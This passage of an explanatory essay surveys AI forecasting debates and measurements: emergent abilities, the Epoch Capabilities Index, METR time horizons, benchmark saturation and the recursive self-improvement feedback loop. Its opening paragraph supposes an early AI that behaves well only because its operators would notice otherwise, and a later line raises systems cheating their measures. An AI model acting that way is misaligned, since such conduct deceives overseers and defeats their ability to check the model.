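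Gradual progress also helps only if people respond to the warnings. Christiano expected that people would probably already be alarmed by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, and governments still didn't build many more vaccine factories. He also expected people to misread some of the warnings. If an early AI learned that its operators would notice actions they disliked, and avoided those actions only for that reason, it would look well behaved to them.

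## Has measured progress been smooth?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely from analogies, but researchers have also measured AI progress. Some of the measurements, such as AI Impacts' data on chess and image recognition, support Christiano's view that progress is smooth. On some newer tests, though, scores have gone from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year. How smooth progress looks depends heavily on what people measure and how they score it.

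### From beginner to champion

People of all skill levels play board games, so the records show how long programs took to get from beginner level to the top human level. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades. Go programs had progressed much as chess programs had, and in January 2015 she thought they were getting close to superhuman play.

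Machine translation and self-driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. Most of the abilities machines mastered in years instead of decades were easy or narrow, such as arithmetic. Grace took this as a sign that general AI would need some time to get from the level of the least competent worker to that of an AI researcher. A mixture of many skills, each improving gradually at a different time, probably wouldn't improve much faster than the individual skills.

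She also saw how this could be wrong. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but by her very rough calculation human brains gain about 300 points for each doubling in size. An AI that scaled as brains do could pass through the human range much faster. One of her readers also objected that much of the difference between a beginner and a grandmaster comes from training, so four decades of chess may be weak evidence of how wide the human range of general intelligence is.

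Progress in Go soon departed from the pattern. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) rated Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in its tests, at 1,929 Elo points and AlphaGo, on a single machine with eight graphics chips, at 2,890. Chess programs, improving at 50 points a year, would have needed about 19 years to gain those 961 points. Go programs had been improving faster than that for about a decade, so AlphaGo was probably less than 19 years ahead of the trend in Go, but it was still a large jump.

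Hardware accounts for much of the gap. With one graphics chip instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone. DeepMind combined a better method with far more computing power than the makers of earlier Go programs usually had. Although the last part of the improvement took only months, Go programs took decades to get from beginner to champion.

### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

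The same question is more worrying for language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. If dangerous abilities appear this way, nobody could foresee them from a smooth scaling law for a model's loss.

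Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the way tasks were scored. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the improvement was smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

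For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between 80% and 95% the model improves steadily at every step, yet its success on the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%. Anyone who looked only at finished tasks would see a useless model turn into a fairly useful one. (A model that notices its own mistakes and fixes them would do better than the table suggests.)

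The word "mirage" is a slight overstatement. People who want a working program or a correct sum need every part to be right, so the rise from 1% to 36% is a real change for them. Giving partial credit makes such a rise easier to predict, but it doesn't make the effects of the rise gradual.

Later research has not settled on one explanation. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fitted S-shaped curves to several supposedly emergent abilities and could predict stronger models' results from those of weaker models, which supports Schaeffer's side. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. To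 use a smoother measure, a forecaster also has to know which ability to measure before that ability appears.

### A single scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get round the limits of any one test. GPT-2 would score zero on a very hard mathematics test, and so would its weaker predecessor. At the other extreme, two strong models might both get nearly everything right on an easy test. In each case the test hides a real difference. The ECI uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for combining 38 tests, which predicts a model's score on a test like this:

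score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is larger when the test's questions are closer together in difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible, much as a chess site can rate its puzzles and players from the same results.

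On this scale, the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI rescales these scores to more convenient numbers. The values below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
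| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later estimated 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Progress on this measure sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Newer models still improve in small steps. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step assignments, according to OpenAI's own figures.

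To meet AI Impacts' ten-year standard, a jump on the ECI would now have to be about 140 points, more than three times the entire gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A single model could put the field two years ahead, which would matter enormously, and not meet the standard.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers and reward a model for getting them right. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test in which models have no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

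A single number also leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse at a test that uses images. The index can show that no recent model is far out of line with its neighbours, but not that each extra point makes the same practical difference.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, the time people take to complete a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They had AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which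 the predicted chance of success is 50%.

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour fails half of all one-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to finish an hour's work. Suppose its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It would then complete a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

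In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives rounded horizons for several leading models. The last column shows the doubling time implied by the change from one row to the next.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
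| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR's estimates come from fitting a trend to many models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates have mostly been around four months.

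These results fit the ECI quite well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its horizon, and that a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 7.6-fold annual growth in the horizon. As with chess ratings, a steady rise in the score can therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time after GPT-5 was about eight months if the true value was 5 hours, which is slower than the old trend, and about six weeks if it was 66. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

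METR was running out of hard tasks. Its original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model can do them all, the results show only a minimum horizon. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and gives Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026, a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

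Mythos caused a small panic because it seemed to have broken METR's chart. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was close to the trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of ability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi acknowledges that the public models alone could be consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models point to a steeper trend. METR's study of the company estimated that its rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

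### How far to trust the horizons

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Some of those times came from very few attempts, and others were estimates for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

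Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. If Fithian is right, later models improved more than the raw horizons suggest, and progress sped up more as well.

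Other critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also points to limits that METR itself listed: every task can be marked automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, unless AI performance on real work has been improving at a different rate.

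OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in its own staff's use, AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Progress was fast, with no obvious jump, but the success rates started much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. This is partly because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this explains only part of the gap, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved, so the real trend could be somewhat faster or slower than these figures suggest.

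### METR's update of November 2026

METR replaced its aging measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research, and concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

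Some abilities were still improving exponentially, mainly those where a computer can check the result, such as programming. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. In one test, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

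One explanation is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and so works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result at once. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then people might disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

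The evaluation-design result doesn't show how close models are to designing a useful evaluation. Like the all-or-nothing scoring of GPT-3's arithmetic, a count of useful designs doesn't measure partial progress. With the count still at zero, models may have hardly improved, or they may have gone from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones. In the second case, the first useful design could come soon and look sudden. Grading each part of a design, for several generations of models, would help to distinguish these cases.

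### When a narrow test makes steady progress look like a jump

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, are among the fastest-rising of any AI test. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the test too easy to remain useful.

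The two scores come from different versions of the test. Before the later score, Epoch AI cut the set to 43 problems and corrected errors, which affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correct solutions get no credit when the official answer is wrong, so the early score may have been a little too low. But these corrections could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

A better explanation is that the test's questions cover a narrow range of difficulty. The table applies the ECI formula to an imaginary model that improves by exactly 0.55 units every year and takes two tests of the same average difficulty. The questions vary widely in difficulty on one test (α = 3) and are nearly all equally hard on the other (α = 10).

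| Year | Score on the wide test | Score on the narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% |

The model improves steadily, but on the narrow test it seems to make no progress for a year and then master the subject within two. People tend to write new tests just beyond what current models can do and stop using them once models pass. They are therefore likely to see many such jumps in test results even if the models' underlying ability is improving steadily.

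For steady progress at 0.55 units a year to take a model from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, a test would need an α of about 10, as in the narrow column. Tier 4's problems may well be that similar in difficulty. But the index averages over many subjects, and mathematics is one of those in which AI has sped up, so models probably also improved at mathematics faster than they did overall. (Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose steeply in the same year.)

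Tests can also make progress look slower than it is. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that leading models went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Over about the same period, they went from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model that already answers three-quarters of the questions correctly can't gain much more, and some of the remaining questions may be faulty, so the GPQA Diamond scores alone could make progress seem to be slowing.

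### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Unlike test questions, open problems in mathematics were not chosen to be just beyond a current model's reach. But they are also scored all-or-nothing, since one gap invalidates a proof. An AI that was slowly getting better at long arguments would therefore solve no famous problems for years and then perhaps solve several within a few months.

Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a proof of an important special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In November Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician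 Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Google had also produced proofs.

These results have been checked to different degrees. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need a long time to read hundreds of papers. The Riemann proof also has a Lean version, and according to Zvi, Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

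A computer can check either length, so the shorter version is no more certain than the longer one, but people are much more likely to understand it. They most need to confirm two small things: that the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. A blogger's report is weak evidence for such a major claim, so it would be wise to treat the proof as provisional until independent number theorists have confirmed both points.

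If the main results hold up, they will be the best example so far of AI progress that felt like a jump to nearly everyone outside the field. Forecasters had some warning, because scores on FrontierMath had been climbing since the start of 2025. But they couldn't predict from those scores when the first major proof would come, just as no one could predict from the steady rise of chess computers' ratings in the 1980s which year Kasparov would lose.

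## Could AI systems that do AI research end gradual progress?

People did nearly all of the research behind the trends described so far. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and if they end up doing most of it, each generation of systems could help produce the next one faster. This feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some forecasters expect the smooth trends to steepen sharply.

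### Hardware overhang

An older argument for a sudden gain does not depend on a feedback loop. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if software were the last missing piece of human-level AI. Computers get cheaper while people search for the software, so a longer search leaves more computing power available to run the finished program. The LessWrong wiki page *Computing Overhang* adds that the brain's algorithms are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI.

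Figures from earlier sections show how large the effect could be. If the missing program needed 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, someone who found it today could run 100,000 copies at once on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If chips had been the last missing piece instead, the first human-level AI would have filled the whole machine, and its owner would have had to wait for more hardware to run more copies. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, going from one copy to 100,000 would take nearly ten years, while with an overhang it would take only as long as copying the program.

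The usual reply is that developers already train on the largest clusters they can afford, so a better method usually replaces a worse one that was already using the same chips. Christiano's 2018 argument also supports expecting gradual progress, since developers have a strong incentive to build a weaker version early if it has any value.

This reply is stronger for training AI models than for running them. Chips that spent 100 days training a model can then run a great many copies of it to do research. But companies seem to be putting this capacity to use gradually. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it had plenty of room to grow, but the growth still took months.

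A learning method that needed much less computation would bring the overhang back. If it could reach human level with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, the largest clusters could already supply hundreds of times that amount.

### One number for the feedback loop

If hardware stopped growing and AI systems did all the research on AI software, better software would let the same chips do more research, but the remaining improvements would also get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

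If r is 1.4, doubling the total effort multiplies software quality by 2^1.4, or about 2.64. The same chips can then do 2.64 times as much research per month. The next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.64 times as long, or about 24% less time. If r is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies quality by only about 1.62, and the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 1.62 times as long, or about 23% more time.

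The table shows how these differences build up if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of total research effort | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.1 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 4.0 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
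| Software gain after all five | 128-fold | 32-fold | 11-fold |

With r at 1.4, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Real software can't improve forever, so r would have to fall at some point. But the first few doublings could matter a great deal even if the process then stopped.

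AI researchers still help when r is below 1. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, where r was about 1, each doubling took a team of fixed size twice as long as the last. With AI researchers that improve along with the software, each doubling would take a year. If r is 0.7, progress slows down, but less than it would with a human team of fixed size.

The calculation also assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately, but developers often have to train a new model for weeks or months to benefit from a better method. Once the intervals in the table got that short, training time would start to slow the loop, unless better methods shortened training too.

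### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do research can propose ideas very quickly, but testing those ideas requires compute. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments. Better software can let a laboratory run more of these systems on the same hardware, but it doesn't give the laboratory more chips.

A simple way to include this is to make the speed of research proportional to the square root of AI labour times the square root of experiment compute. Doubling the AI labour alone then speeds up research by only 41%. If r is 1.4, doubling total effort raises software quality 2.64-fold, but research becomes only √2.64, or 1.62, times as fast. The next doubling of effort therefore takes 23% longer than the last. Progress now slows down instead of exploding, exactly as it would have with an r of 0.7 before experiment compute was included.

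If research speed depends on AI labour raised to the power a, progress speeds up only when a × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.4, a must be above about 0.71. If extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use, a is zero and each doubling of effort takes twice as long as the one before.

The bottleneck could be looser than this, because more efficient algorithms may let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, and better AI researchers may waste fewer experiments. It could also be tighter, because the experiments behind new methods have been getting bigger and some algorithms are only beneficial at large scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts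 of each, or just ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even the managers' answers would be better evidence than what is public now.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength to see whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

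One is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold each year. Another is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. From the relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate a rise of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The last is how much research effort rises with each extra point of capability. There is hardly any evidence about this, so they calculated that it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

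They then compared this with reports from Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 staff were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point; at 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

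Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the results of their calculation for other estimates of this rate that they list, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
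| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. But the 9% comes from self-reports, which are probably exaggerated, and research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling the question.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. At 9% per point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads, through better AI researchers, to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The total would have no limit only if the loop were at full strength. If people and chips keep increasing as before, algorithms will eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help, and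 stay at that pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held around 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

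METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

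When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The other companies may also have sped up less, or may be withholding their best models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that adding new unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7-fold, the figure Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9-fold.

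METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, though compute was still growing and contributing to progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain this is. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI would be adding 80% of the old pace, and other causes of the acceleration would be adding 20%. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

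These results are consistent with a loop that is still below the threshold. If better algorithms supplied about 40% of earlier progress and compute supplied the rest, then improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast would raise total progress to 1.6 times its old rate, which is within METR's interval. A year of data isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's progress has settled into a new, faster trend or is still speeding up.

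Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up the company. If the staff are even half right, most of their extra speed isn't turning into faster progress, as we would expect if something other than their own work limits the company.

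Counts of computer code are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that if the quality hadn't changed, standard economic models would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The amount of code can also rise because the code is more verbose or because people take on projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

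METR's staff had not expected so large an effect. Given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, they had not expected a marked acceleration unless other inputs grew remarkably fast. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident that its final view is right.

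Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

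Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks. His reason is plausible, but the redactions force the public to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for predicting what happens next.

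METR had a second disagreement with Anthropic's public account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

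### Reasons to expect less

Sceptics can point out that in most fields the same research effort yields less over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed increasing amounts of research to keep growing at the same rate. Naam's earlier argument, that the difficulty of designing intelligence may rise very steeply, is an extreme version of this point. In terms of the loop, he expects r to be low.

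Naam's other evidence, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents, also suggests that AI systems cannot yet run the research loop by themselves. Even in October 2026, the agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and somebody has to notice each failure and deal with it.

AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI improves only one of them, it can't cut the total by more than half. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve only twofold. Either problem could produce what the researchers call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining parts.

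The spurt could be narrow as well as short, because much of the work of making algorithms more efficient has results that can be checked, and AI systems learn that kind of work most easily. They could get much better at improving AI, mathematics and programming while their usefulness elsewhere rose slowly. METR's figures don't rule this out, because the index it used also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR lists that concentration as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

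METR could also have underestimated it. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Politics could slow the feedback loop of AI systems improving AI, even without technical limits. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays matter more if experiments and training depend on new chips than if researchers can manage with the chips they have.

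### What forecasters made of it

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He accepts that current systems are narrow and worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that AI research is one of the narrow fields they can master, because it has plenty of measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods also tend to work in other fields. The Transformer was invented for translation and turned out to be good at nearly everything else.

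One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing measures that a system can't cheat and getting the data for them. The models' failure to design useful evaluations in METR's November test supports her view. Patel is right that some good measures already exist, so this difficulty needn't stop the loop from starting, but it might limit how far progress on those measures carries over to everything else.

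Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found, more surprisingly, that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. The gains from data came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expert knowledge of the subject matter. AI systems could presumably learn to do this too. But developers also spend heavily on data for later stages of training, and a study of public text collections can't show how much of that work AI could take over.

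The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's own data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a trend is a risky way to forecast full automation because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. METR found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of early signs that this might change.

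In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how likely AI was to make enormous progress with a roughly fixed supply of chips and outside data. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, because he didn't think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

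Erdil said he disagreed with Christiano about this too. In the previous episode, Christiano told Patel why extreme superintelligence could come soon. That is consistent with Christiano's older case for gradual progress, because a feedback loop that strengthens gradually can still become very fast.

Neither man's estimate follows from a measured value of r, because nobody has a measurement that includes today's AI researchers. But past forecasts are a reason to take the higher numbers seriously. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Just over a year later, METR judged that one leading company's progress had already doubled in speed. This happened sooner than most of METR's own researchers had expected, although it falls short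 of threefold and isn't the same measure.

### A jump or a very steep slope?

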